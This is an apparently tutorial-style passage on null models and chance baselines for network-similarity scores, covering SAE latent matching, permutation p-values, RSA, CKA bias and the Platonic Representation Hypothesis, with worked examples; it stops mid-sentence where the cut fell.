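# Null Models and Chance Baselines for Claims That Two Networks Share Features

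## Shared features, similarity scores and null models

Artificial neural networks learn a task from examples by adjusting many numerical weights. Two networks that start from different random weights end up with different weights after training, but both may have learned to detect the same things, such as edges in a picture or text in French. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations behind a network's behaviour, want to know how often this happens, because findings about one network might carry over to others that have learned the same things. Neuroscientists compare brains with each other and with computer models in much the same way.

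The evidence that two networks share features is usually a similarity score. A score of 0.8 may be remarkable, or it may be roughly what two networks with nothing relevant in common would give. Distinguishing these cases requires a null model, which is a procedure that generates data without the relation being tested while keeping other specified properties of the real data. The similarity scores computed from the generated data are the chance baseline.

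### From neurons to latents

When a network processes an input, each of its units (neurons) takes a numerical value, called its activation. A layer of 512 units therefore turns every input into a list of 512 numbers, which is a point in a 512-dimensional activation space. The layer's representation is the matrix formed by stacking these lists, with one row per input and one column per unit. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". Much of the field assumes that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, so that projecting an input's list of activations onto that direction measures how strongly the feature is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats this assumption as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

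Most features don't have their own neuron. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic. A common explanation, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explored in very small networks, is that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. This works tolerably as long as few features are active at once, but it makes each neuron help represent many features.

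Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that rotation alone can also make neurons polysemantic, without superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features at right angles, one on each neuron. If both feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron carries a mixture of the two features, but the directions still don't overlap and no information is lost.

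A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first in order to find directions instead of neurons. Its learned units are called latents, and each latent has two vectors. The encoder vector decides when the latent fires: the SAE multiplies it with the activation (a dot product), adds a bias, and sets negative results to zero. The decoder vector is what the latent writes when it fires. The SAE scales each decoder vector by its latent's firing strength and adds them up, so that an activation x becomes

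x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

where fᵢ(x) is the firing strength of latent i, dᵢ its decoder vector and b a constant offset. Training reduces the squared error of this reconstruction and at the same time penalises the total firing strength. (A popular variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest firing strengths for each input.)

The pressure towards sparsity matters because the dictionary, the full set of decoder vectors, usually has many more vectors than the activation space has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons, then studied one with 4,096 closely. With 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions, the same activation can be written as a weighted sum in infinitely many ways, and training favours those that use few terms.

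The researcher chooses the dictionary size, which affects the latents an SAE produces. Barez and colleagues describe how one latent in a small dictionary often splits into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. It therefore helps to distinguish a latent, which an SAE produces, from the feature one hopes it tracks.

### What "the same features" can mean

The most literal reading is that individual features in one network have counterparts in the other. For example, both networks might have a direction for French text. The claim can be about neurons, latents or small groups of either. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) developed a theory of matches between sets of neurons in two networks, which breaks them down into matches that cannot be divided further. The networks agree in detail if many of these smallest matches pair one neuron with one neuron. If all of them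 are between large groups, the representations can reasonably be called different, at least in their details.

A weaker-sounding claim is that the two spaces have the same geometry. This requires only that points or directions have the same arrangement relative to each other, so individual neurons may differ completely. For example, rotating the two-neuron layer preserves every distance between inputs, yet each neuron correlates at only 0.71 with its activations before the rotation (if the two features vary independently and equally). Neuroscientists often test for shared geometry by correlating two tables of distances between responses, known as representational dissimilarity matrices. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the idea to dictionaries. They hypothesised that even where SAEs on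 different language models learn different latents, the relations between the latents are similar. As one motivating example, they cited earlier work that found the months of the year arranged in a circle in GPT-2, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B.

Testing whether matched features have the same effect on output requires deleting one latent's contribution, recording how the network's output changes on each input, and repeating this for its supposed partner. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov et al., 2026) defines a similarity score based on these output changes, along with scores for decoder vectors and firing patterns. It also shows that two latents can write in exactly the same direction without ever firing on the same input.

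None of these claims implies the others in general, but papers about "universal" features switch between them fairly easily. Barez and colleagues make a related distinction between weak universality, where networks converge on the same algorithms, and strong universality, where the internal representations themselves converge. They judge the strong form less well supported. The evidence for it is mostly similarity scores, and recent studies have found those results fragile.

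### Scores and matching rules

Two elementary scores turn up almost everywhere. The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + … + uₙvₙ) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. The Pearson correlation is the cosine similarity after subtracting each vector's mean from its entries.

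Cosine similarity usually compares decoder vectors, which makes sense only if both SAEs take their input from the same place in the same network. Across networks, the coordinates have no common meaning, and their number may differ. For example, the language models Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m have activation spaces of 512 and 768 dimensions. Pearson correlation avoids this problem by comparing how strongly latents fire on a common set of inputs. Lan and colleagues paired latents across models this way. They compared only models that split text into the same tokens (the word pieces a language model takes as input), so that the two lists of firing strengths lined up.

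Latents come in no particular order, so we also need a rule for choosing which pairs to score. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each latent in A with the latent in B that scores highest with it, and lets several latents in A share a partner. Optimal one-to-one matching forbids sharing and picks the assignment with the highest total score. Researchers usually compute it with the Hungarian algorithm and often call it Hungarian matching. Suppose latent A1 scores 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2, while A2 scores 0.85 with B1 and 0.1 with B2. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both with B1, for an average of 0.875. Optimal one-to-one matching pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, because A2 scores so low with B2, and averages 0.825.

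Average similarity under nearest-neighbour matching can never be lower than under one-to-one matching, as *Convergent Learning* (2015) noted in an early comparison of neurons across image networks. Where the two rules chose different partners for a neuron, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. The paper hypothesises that this may happen because the networks devote different numbers of units to the same subspace, which leaves some units without a good one-to-one partner.

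Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the same layer of Pythia-160m. They used the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They called a latent shared if the Hungarian algorithm gave it the same partner by encoder vectors and by decoder vectors, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both times. By that rule 42% of latents were shared, and nearest-neighbour matching gave almost the same figure. The cut-off is a sensible convention, since the similarities fell into a high cluster and a low one, but it is not a null model because it doesn't establish how many latents would pass between dictionaries with no features in common.

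### What a null model keeps and what it destroys

A description of a null model must state what the randomisation preserves, because "random" alone doesn't specify this. Brain networks can be randomised in many ways, and the brain-dynamics study *FDTest* used three. The loosest moved connections around at random and kept only the overall collection of connection strengths. Another also kept the total strength going into and out of each brain region. The last left every connection in place and permuted the strengths among them. If a property survives one kind of randomisation but vanishes under another, the difference indicates which feature of the real network the property depends on.

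For two networks that have seen the same inputs, the simplest null is to shuffle the inputs of one. This keeps every value that each feature takes, so its mean, its spread and the fraction of zeros stay as they were. It destroys the link between what A does on an input and what B does on that same input. Do this K times, recompute the score each time, and the permutation p-value is

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as large as the observed one) / (K + 1)

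The formula assumes exchangeability, meaning that relabelling the samples leaves their joint distribution unchanged if the null hypothesis is true. Under that condition, the real arrangement is as likely as any of the K shuffles to land at any given rank, so the added ones in the formula count it as one more draw.

Leaving them out produces too many false positives, as Phipson and Smyth (2010) show in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*. With 20 simulated null scores and a nominal error rate of 5%, the uncorrected formula rejects a true null 2 times in 21, or nearly 10% of the time. It also produces p-values of exactly zero, which no correction for multiple testing can fix. In their example of 30,000 genes and 1,000 permutations per gene, about 30 genes get a p-value of zero even though no gene has a real effect. The same problem arises when testing the latents of a 32,768-latent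 dictionary one at a time.

Here is the whole procedure on a scale small enough for pencil and paper. Networks A and B each have one feature, and both networks see the same five inputs. A's feature responds with 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and B's with 1, 0, 2, 4 and 3. Both have mean 2. Subtracting it leaves (−2, −1, 0, 1, 2) and (−1, −2, 0, 2, 1). The products sum to 2 + 2 + 0 + 2 + 2 = 8, the squares in each list sum to 10, and so the correlation is 8/10 = 0.8. Now keep A fixed and shuffle B:

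| B's responses, in the order paired with A | Sum of products | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 2, 4, 3 (real pairing) | 8 | 0.8 |
| 4, 2, 0, 3, 1 | −5 | −0.5 |
| 0, 3, 1, 2, 4 | 7 | 0.7 |
| 2, 4, 3, 0, 1 | −6 | −0.6 |
| 3, 0, 4, 1, 2 | −1 | −0.1 |

No shuffle reaches 0.8, but with K = 4 the p-value is (1 + 0)/(4 + 1) = 0.2, the lowest that four shuffles can give. Five numbers have only 120 orderings, so we can also try them all. Seven of the other 119 score 0.8 or more, so p = (1 + 7)/(119 + 1), about 0.067, which means a random ordering scores at least 0.8 one time in fifteen.

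Conversely, a very weak correlation can be statistically significant, and with large networks this is the more common trap. Shuffled correlations scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1) for n inputs, which is 0.5 for five inputs and 0.01 for ten thousand. A correlation of 0.05 over ten thousand independent inputs therefore lies five standard deviations above the null, and hardly any shuffle will match it, even though the two features are almost unrelated. The p-value measures only how rarely the null produces such a score, so one also has to report the effect size, as the score itself together with its distance from the typical null score. *A simulated annealing algorithm for randomizing weighted networks* makes the same distinction for brain networks, between using null networks for statistical inference and using them as a benchmark to rescale the measurement.

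The example also left out the search for a partner. Suppose B has 1,200 features instead of one, none of them related to A's, and each responds with the numbers 0 to 4 in a random order. On average, ten of them will match A's feature perfectly, because five numbers can be ordered in 120 ways. Nearest-neighbour matching will find one of these and report a correlation of 1. Shuffling the inputs for that chosen pair alone gives p = 1/120, which looks significant. Repeating the search after every shuffle gives null scores of 1 nearly every time, so the observed correlation is no longer significant. A null has to repeat every step applied to the real data, including the matching.

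Each null model tests only one alternative explanation. Suppose that, over thousands of inputs, a latent for French text in one language model correlates at 0.8 with a latent in another. Shuffling the inputs would bring the correlation close to zero, so the two latents don't fire independently. But two latents that both happen to fire more in long documents would also pass this test. Random pairs of latents from the two dictionaries are a better baseline for whether this pair is unusually alike. Testing whether training had anything to do with the match requires rerunning the analysis on networks with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) identifies the hard cases as effects that are large compared with chance but not compared with a randomised network.

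Lan and colleagues faced the same choice when they compared groups of latents for a concept such as emotions. They shuffled the pairing within the two groups to test whether the pairing mattered, and drew random groups of the same size to test whether the concept mattered. People call all of these baselines "chance", but a score can be far above one and no higher than another, so "above chance" has no meaning until the author specifies the null.

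## Shuffled condition labels in representational similarity analysis

In representational similarity analysis (RSA), "above chance" usually means above the scores obtained after shuffling the stimulus labels. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed RSA in *Representational similarity analysis* to connect brain recordings with behaviour and computational models. Nobody knows which unit of a model should correspond to which neuron, or to which voxel (a small block of tissue) in a brain scan, and the same problem arises between two people, two species or two artificial networks. RSA avoids this problem by comparing the distances between responses instead of the responses themselves.

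### From responses to a score

The researcher first records how each system responds to the same n stimuli. Neuroscientists call these "conditions" because some experiments vary a task or a movement instead. The researcher then computes the distance between every pair of responses within each system, commonly using the Euclidean distance or one minus the Pearson correlation of the two response patterns. Each system's distances form a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM), a symmetric table with zeros on the diagonal and n(n − 1)/2 distinct entries off it. The RSA score is the correlation between the entries of the two systems' RDMs.

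*A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) recommends using a rank correlation to compare the two systems' distances. It measures only how well the systems agree on which pairs of conditions are further apart, which is safer when a brain scanner may distort the distances themselves.

This example uses four pictures (a cat, a dog, a car and a lorry) and two networks with a single unit each, to keep the arithmetic simple. Network A responds to the pictures with 0, 1, 4 and 6, and network B with 0, 4, 9 and 15.

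| Pair | Distance in A | Distance in B | B after swapping the labels "cat" and "car" |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat–dog | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| cat–car | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| cat–lorry | 6 | 15 | 6 |
| dog–car | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| dog–lorry | 5 | 11 | 11 |
| car–lorry | 2 | 6 | 15 |

The six distances have the same order in both networks, except that the second and third smallest, dog–car and car–lorry, are reversed. The rank correlation is 0.94. Swapping two labels in B lowers it to 0.14. The calculation would be the same if A had 500 units and B were a brain area with 900 voxels.

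### Shuffling conditions and shuffling distances

The usual significance test for a correlation assumes independent observations, but the entries of an RDM aren't independent. If noise moved B's response to the lorry from 15 to 12, all three distances involving the lorry would shrink by 3. In general, each response affects n − 1 entries. Nili and colleagues demonstrate their toolbox with 92 images, which give 4,186 distances. Under the usual test, these would count as 4,186 independent observations, and a correlation of about 0.03 would be significant at the 5% level, even though the distances are computed from only 92 responses.

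The remedy is to shuffle the conditions of one system and recompute the score. This means permuting the rows and columns of its RDM in the same way, a procedure known as the Mantel test. In the last column of the table, swapping "cat" and "car" exchanges the entry for cat–dog with that for dog–car, and the entry for cat–lorry with that for car–lorry. The other two entries don't change. The shuffled table still contains the distances between B's four actual responses, so shuffling preserves the dependence among entries and removes only their correspondence with A's conditions.

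Shuffling the six distances freely would not preserve this dependence. A free shuffle can put the cat 4 from the dog, the dog 5 from the car and the cat 15 from the car, which is impossible for any three points. Of the 24 ways to relabel four conditions, only the original labeling reaches a correlation of 0.94, so p = 1/24, or about 0.04. Of the 720 ways to order six distances, six reach it, so p = 6/720, or about 0.008. The free shuffle's p-value is five times too small because, under the null hypothesis, the conditions are exchangeable but the distances are not.

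Luke Chang warns of the same optimism in teaching notes on RSA, but also finds the Mantel test too conservative for small samples and considers the best way to do inference here an open question.

The number of conditions limits how small p can be. With four conditions, p cannot fall below 0.04 even if the two geometries agree perfectly. Eight conditions allow 40,320 relabellings and a smallest p of about 0.00002. With more conditions, researchers draw a random sample of relabellings; Kriegeskorte and colleagues suggested 10,000. Nili and colleagues give seven conditions as the bare minimum, and their toolbox requires 20.

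The smallest possible p is larger when one of the RDMs contains many ties. For example, a model might predict only that animals resemble animals and vehicles resemble vehicles. With two animals and two vehicles, 8 of the 24 relabellings leave the model's RDM unchanged, so p cannot fall below 1/3. With four of each, the 40,320 relabellings produce only 35 different RDMs, and the smallest possible p is about 0.03.

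### Generalising to new subjects and new stimuli

A label shuffle supports a conclusion about the subjects in the experiment, but neuroscientists usually want to draw conclusions about people in general. With at least 12 subjects, the toolbox of Nili and colleagues therefore defaults to computing one RSA score per subject and applying a signed-rank test, which ranks the scores by absolute size and checks whether the positive ones outweigh the negative ones. Each subject contributes a single number, so the dependence among distances within an RDM no longer matters. With fewer subjects, the toolbox falls back on shuffling the labels. For artificial networks, training runs from different seeds could serve as subjects.

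Both tests against zero are easy to pass. In a simulation with 12 subjects and a known true geometry, Nili and colleagues found that all but one of their candidate models were significantly related to the simulated brain data, including several with very small correlations. They call a significant relationship "a very low bar" for explaining what a brain area computes, and recommend comparing models with each other.

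For that comparison, the null hypothesis is that both models are related to the brain equally well. Shuffled labels are the wrong null because they simulate a model that is unrelated to the brain. The toolbox instead applies the signed-rank test to the difference between the two models' scores in each subject, or resamples the stimuli. The choice of rank correlation can also change which model scores higher. In the same simulation, two crude models that predicted only categories significantly outperformed the true model under Spearman's correlation, but the true model ranked first under Kendall's τ_A, which handles tied predictions differently.

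The signed-rank test also treats the stimuli as fixed, which can lead to many false positives. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, simulated two models that predicted the data equally well over 1,000 conditions. They then drew a smaller sample of conditions for each simulated experiment and tested whether the models differed. When tests allowed only for variation between subjects, the false-positive rate rose with the number of subjects, reaching 60% with 40 subjects. Any small sample of stimuli favours one of the models by chance, and since all subjects see the same stimuli, adding subjects only makes the estimate of that chance advantage more precise. The same would probably happen when comparing many training runs on one small set of prompts.

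Schütt and colleagues address this by bootstrapping, which means drawing subjects and conditions from the data with replacement, recomputing the scores, and using their spread as an estimate of the uncertainty. Resampling both at once overshoots, because measurement noise enters the estimated variance three times. Their correction combines it with the variances from resampling subjects alone and conditions alone:

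corrected variance = 2 × (variance over subjects + variance over conditions) − variance over both

Each of the single variances contains the noise once, so the noise terms add up to 4 − 3 = 1. With the correction, false positives stayed below the nominal 5%, and the uncertainty estimates were accurate with at least about 20 subjects and 40 conditions. For models with adjustable parameters, Schütt and colleagues add cross-validation, fitting the parameters on some subjects and conditions and scoring the model on others, so that a flexible model does not score higher by fitting noise.

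They also generated artificial brain scans from single layers of AlexNet, an image-recognition network, and checked whether the analysis could identify the layer. A wrong layer fit significantly better than the right one in only 0.3% of simulations. But when the analysis did not account for each voxel averaging over many units, it systematically selected the wrong layer, and better error bars don't correct that error.

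The newer toolbox still offers a test against chance, which was statistically valid in the simulations. Schütt and colleagues nevertheless emphasize comparing models with each other and with the noise ceiling, the highest score a perfect model could reach on such noisy data. They do so because RDM correlations tend to be positive even between very different representations, since physically similar stimuli tend to produce similar responses in any representation. They warn against treating a significant score as support for the particular model that achieved it.

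### Confounds that survive the shuffle

Rejecting the null hypothesis of shuffled labels shows only that the two geometries are related somehow. Two photographs of the same cat on the same sofa have similar pixels, and almost any system that processes images will respond to them similarly. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) points out that this can make even random networks with totally different functional behaviour look alike, especially in their first few layers. Shuffling the labels doesn't control for this, because it separates B's responses from the pixels as well as from A's responses, so pixel similarity raises the real score but not the null scores.

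The paper's remedy is to adjust for the similarity structure of the inputs before comparing the networks. This makes sense if the question is what the networks have in common beyond their inputs. But the adjustment could also remove some genuine agreement, since a feature both networks learned may well correlate with pixel similarity.

The order of conditions in a task can have a similar effect in functional MRI, which tracks neural activity through slow changes in blood oxygen. Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019), in *Representational structure or task structure?*, reanalysed scans of people doing a decision task with 16 conditions, in which some conditions usually followed certain others. In the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, RSA arranged the conditions into three groups that matched the structure of the task. Pure white noise put through the same analysis gave nearly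 the same result, so the grouping alone does not show that this region represents the task. The RDM-like matrix from noise explained 84% (± 12) of the variance in the off-diagonal entries of the real one.

The reason lies in how researchers estimate the response to each condition. They model the measured signal Y as Xβ + ε, where X contains the expected time course of the signal for every condition, β the response patterns and ε the noise. The standard estimate is

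β̂ = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY = β + (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε

so it equals the true patterns plus transformed noise. The blood response to an event typically outlasts 12 seconds. If one condition often comes shortly after another, their time courses in X overlap, and the errors in their estimated patterns become correlated. The two conditions then look related (more alike or less alike) for reasons of timing. Skipping the estimation step doesn't solve the problem, because noise in brain scans is itself correlated over time. Cai and colleagues took scans of people at rest, pretended that the task had been going on, and again found structure. The theoretical bias explained about half of its variance.

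Two brain areas scanned together share this bias, and a brain area may also share it with any model whose RDM resembles the task's structure. Shuffling the condition labels would break the link between the conditions and their timing, so the null would not include the bias. Running noise through the complete analysis with the original timing, as Cai and colleagues did, gives a more suitable null.

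They also compare several remedies. Randomising the order of conditions well prevents much of the bias. Comparing patterns from separate scanning runs also helps, because the noise in different runs is independent. Their own method, Bayesian RSA, estimates the similarity structure directly from the raw scans without first estimating the patterns. It greatly reduces the bias, though some remains when the signal is very weak.

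### High scores from different features

Better experimental design can deal with task order, but confounds within the stimuli are harder to remove. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) built networks to show how much such confounds can mislead. They trained one image classifier on ordinary photographs in ten categories, and others on the same photographs with one altered pixel whose position indicated the category. The ordinary classifier ignored the pixel, while the others relied on it entirely, classifying perfectly when it was present and at about chance when it was missing.

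In one version, Dujmović and colleagues chose the ten pixel positions so that the distances between them closely followed the distances between categories in the ordinary network. On images with the pixel, the RSA score between the two networks came close to the score between two normally trained networks. The score was much lower with other pixel positions, and low on images without the pixel. Dujmović and colleagues call the high score between different systems a mimic effect, and its dependence on the test images a modulation effect.

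The same trick worked on recordings from the macaque inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects. A network that relied on a small white patch matched the monkey data as well as one trained on natural images. But in both experiments the positions were worked out from the geometry they were supposed to match, so one could reasonably object that real confounds are unlikely to line up so well.

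The last experiment partly answers this objection. For human brain data, Dujmović and colleagues placed the pixels by hand without consulting the brain RDM, keeping animate categories closer to each other than to inanimate ones, and faces closer to other faces than to bodies. The network trained on these pixels again scored as high as a normally trained one, whereas a network trained on randomly positioned pixels scored significantly lower. Many properties of natural images follow such a hierarchy. For example, cats and dogs resemble each other more than they resemble aeroplanes in shape, colour and texture. This makes a mimic effect plausible in ordinary datasets but, as Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge, doesn't establish that any published result is due to one.

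Defenders of RSA can reply that the geometry is the representation. On this view, called holism, an internal state gets its meaning from its relations to other internal states, so two systems with the same geometry represent the world in the same way by definition. Dujmović and colleagues answer that even a holist should worry about a similarity that vanishes when the test images change. They attribute a related defence to Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen, that RSA is designed to leave out how information is spread over neurons because this may not matter to another brain area reading it out. Dujmović and colleagues accept this, but say that RSA also leaves out which properties of the stimulus the system responds to, which is usually what researchers want to know.

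A high score on a set of images doesn't establish that two networks detect the same features, because they may respond to different properties that vary together in those images. Cross-validation doesn't rule this out, because the held-out images usually contain the same confound. Dujmović and colleagues recommend testing on more varied datasets, running controlled experiments that separate the candidate properties, and using stimuli on which the competing models make different predictions.

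Low scores can be misleading too. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) separates the part of a network's geometry that matters for its task from the part that doesn't, and shows that the irrelevant part can dominate the raw RSA score, so functionally equivalent networks can appear arbitrarily different. For example, two language models might both have a direction for French text, while one also has much larger activations that track document length. The distances in that model's RDM would mostly reflect length, and the RSA score could be close to zero even though both models represent French.

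## Chance similarity in high-dimensional representations

Shuffling the condition labels brings an RSA score to zero on average, because a correlation subtracts the mean distance first. Many other similarity scores do not average zero for unrelated representations. Two wide layers of independent random numbers can score 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the width of the layers and the number of inputs. Large models may therefore score higher than small ones only because they are large.

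The best-known of these scores is centered kernel alignment (CKA). *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed it for comparing neural networks and showed that it reliably finds corresponding representations in networks trained from different initial weights.

### The chance value of CKA

To compute linear CKA, subtract each unit's mean from its column in the representation X of network A, then multiply X by its own transpose. The result, K = XXᵀ, is an n × n table called the Gram matrix, which contains the dot product of the activations for every pair of inputs. Network B gives a second table L, which has the same size even if B has a different number of units. Linear CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables, with each read as one long list of numbers:

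CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

The sums run over all pairs of inputs, including each input paired with itself. Rotating or uniformly rescaling either representation doesn't change the score.

Now suppose that both networks have d units and that every activation is an independent random draw with mean 0 and variance 1. Such data are isotropic, meaning that they vary equally in every direction. A diagonal entry Kᵢᵢ is the sum of d squares, so it is about d. An off-diagonal entry is the sum of d products that are as often negative as positive, so it averages zero, and its square averages d. This is enough to estimate each part of the formula:

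- In the numerator, the n diagonal terms contribute about d² each, or nd² in total. The off-diagonal terms roughly cancel.
- In each sum of squares below, the diagonal again contributes nd², and the roughly n² off-diagonal entries contribute d each, or n²d in total.

CKA ≈ nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d / (n + d)

With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated representations of width 768 score about 768/1,792 = 0.43, and two of width 4,096 score about 4,096/5,120 = 0.80. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) cites a slightly more exact approximation, d/(n + d + 1) for n inputs and two representations of width d. For unequal widths, the approximation is the geometric mean of the two equal-width values, so random layers of widths 768 and 4,096 would score about 0.59.

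Random points in a space with many dimensions all lie at nearly the same distance from each other, so any two such clouds of points have nearly the same shape. This similarity doesn't depend on which input each point represents, and it shrinks as the number of inputs grows. With 100,000 inputs, the two layers of width 4,096 would score only 0.04.

### Effective dimensions

Real activations usually inflate CKA less than this, because most of their variation lies along relatively few directions. The participation ratio measures how many. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along the representation's principal directions, then

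PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

This equals r if the variance is spread equally over r directions, and is close to 1 if a single direction carries nearly all of it. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, use it to give the exact average of linear CKA over all shuffles of the inputs:

chance CKA = √(PR of A × PR of B) / (n − 1)

For the random layers of width 4,096, the participation ratio on 1,024 inputs is about 819, which again gives a chance CKA of 0.80. If two real layers of the same width had participation ratios of 50, their chance CKA would be 0.05. The chance value therefore can't be determined from a model's width alone, and it can differ between layers of the same model.

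The formula also implies that damaging a representation can raise its score. Adding noise in all directions makes activations more isotropic, which increases the participation ratio. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports this effect in language models, where adding isotropic noise to a representation raised CKA, as did shuffling to break the correspondence between inputs.

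### Canonical correlation and neighbour overlap

The problem is worse in canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older method that Kornblith and colleagues wanted to improve on. CCA finds one direction in each representation so that the projections onto the two directions correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs whose projections are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and researchers average the resulting correlations.

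Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for the directions in two representations that correlate most strongly, and with many units it can find high correlations by chance. If n − 1 units are linearly independent after centering, some direction reproduces any pattern of mean-zero values over n inputs, just as a regression with as many predictors as data points fits perfectly. CCA will then find correlations of 1 in random data. For two unrelated isotropic representations with d units each, where d is less than n − 1, the average squared correlation is d/(n − 1), which is 0.75 for 768 units and 1,024 inputs. Kornblith and colleagues show that no score that ignores invertible linear transformations can measure meaningful similarity when a representation has more dimensions than there are data points.

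Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap avoids most of this. For each input, list the k other inputs with the most similar activations in network A, do the same in network B, and record what fraction of the two lists agrees. The score is the average over all inputs. If the networks are unrelated, B's list is a random draw from the other n − 1 inputs, and each member has a chance of k/(n − 1) of being on A's list. The chance value is therefore

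k / (n − 1)

or about 0.01 for k = 10 and n = 1,024. It is the same for 768 units as for 4,096, and the researcher can keep k and n constant across all comparisons. The cost is that neighbour overlap ignores the distances themselves. Two networks get a perfect score if they agree on who is near whom, even if one of them places the neighbours much closer together.

### Debiased CKA

In the derivation above, the whole chance value of CKA came from the diagonal of the Gram matrices, where each input is compared with itself. Debiased CKA removes those entries. Set the diagonals of K and L to zero, write kᵢ and lᵢ for the sums of their rows, and compute

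H(K, L) = [Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ + (Σ kᵢ)(Σ lᵢ) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 Σ kᵢlᵢ / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

The second and third terms replace mean subtraction. Debiased CKA is H(K, L) divided by √(H(K, K) × H(L, L)). It can be negative, and Shi and colleagues show that its average over shuffles is exactly zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.0014 for 1,024 inputs, whatever the width.

Murphy and colleagues demonstrate the difference on brain recordings, which often have far more measurements than stimuli. They compared the layers of two image classifiers with the responses of people looking at photographs, recorded by functional MRI or by magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields of brain activity. Ordinary CKA rose from layer to layer, but it also rose after they shuffled the photographs, so the rise alone is not evidence that later layers are more brain-like. The shuffled scores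 were as high as the real ones with MEG and only slightly lower with functional MRI. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled data and slightly positive for the real functional MRI data, and it showed no alignment for MEG.

A second bias arises because a brain recording also captures only a small sample of neurons. Two electrodes that pick up different neurons from the same population will give somewhat different Gram matrices, so CKA will understate the similarity even after the correction for input sampling. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) introduces an estimator that corrects for the sampling of both inputs and neurons. The second correction usually matters less for artificial networks, since one can record every unit.

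*Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) notes that corrections can reduce the bias of CKA but not eliminate it, and that they often increase variance. It proposes a related distance measure that has an unbiased estimator.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Chance similarity matters for an ambitious claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data and for different purposes. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave. Pictures and texts are like shadows of the same world, and a sufficiently good model of either would have to represent that world.

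Huh and colleagues offer three reasons to expect models' representations to converge. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer possibilities. Larger models are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Deep networks also tend towards simple solutions, which narrows the possibilities further. They prove a version of the claim for an idealised world in which every kind of observation preserves all the information about the underlying events. Real captions leave some of that information out, and Huh and colleagues accept that models can't converge on information that only one of them receives.

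Huh and colleagues' main evidence comes from 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. A vision model processed the images and a language model the captions, and the score was neighbour overlap with k = 10. Language models that were better at predicting text overlapped more with vision models, and better vision models overlapped more with language models. The scores reached only about 0.16, well above the chance value of 0.01 but far below the maximum of 1. They leave open whether a score of 0.16 indicates strong alignment with some noise or weak alignment with most of the differences still to explain.

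*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that the trend in the original paper was limited to one score, neighbour overlap, and examines how width, depth and modality (the kind of data) bias the measurement.

### Calibrating for width and depth

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) reran the comparison with a null model and identified two confounders that grow with model size. One is width, which raises the chance value of CKA as described above and also distorts the comparison of representations that are related. In their example, two networks share a signal that would give a true CKA of 0.25 with unlimited inputs. If the number of inputs stays fixed while both networks get wider, the measured CKA approaches 1.

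The other confounder is depth. Nobody knows in advance which layer of a language model should correspond to which layer of a vision model, so researchers usually compare all of them and report the highest score. A 12-layer model and a 32-layer model have 384 layer pairs, and picking the best of them inflates the chance score, just as picking the best match among many features does. Gröger and colleagues show that the expected inflation is at most proportional to σ√(log M), where M is the number of pairs and σ bounds the spread of the chance scores. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the effective number of comparisons is smaller than M, but the maximum still tends to rise with the number of layers. In simulations with random layers, the maximum CKA was clearly higher for models with 128 layers than for models with 2.

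Their remedy is to repeat the entire search in the null model:

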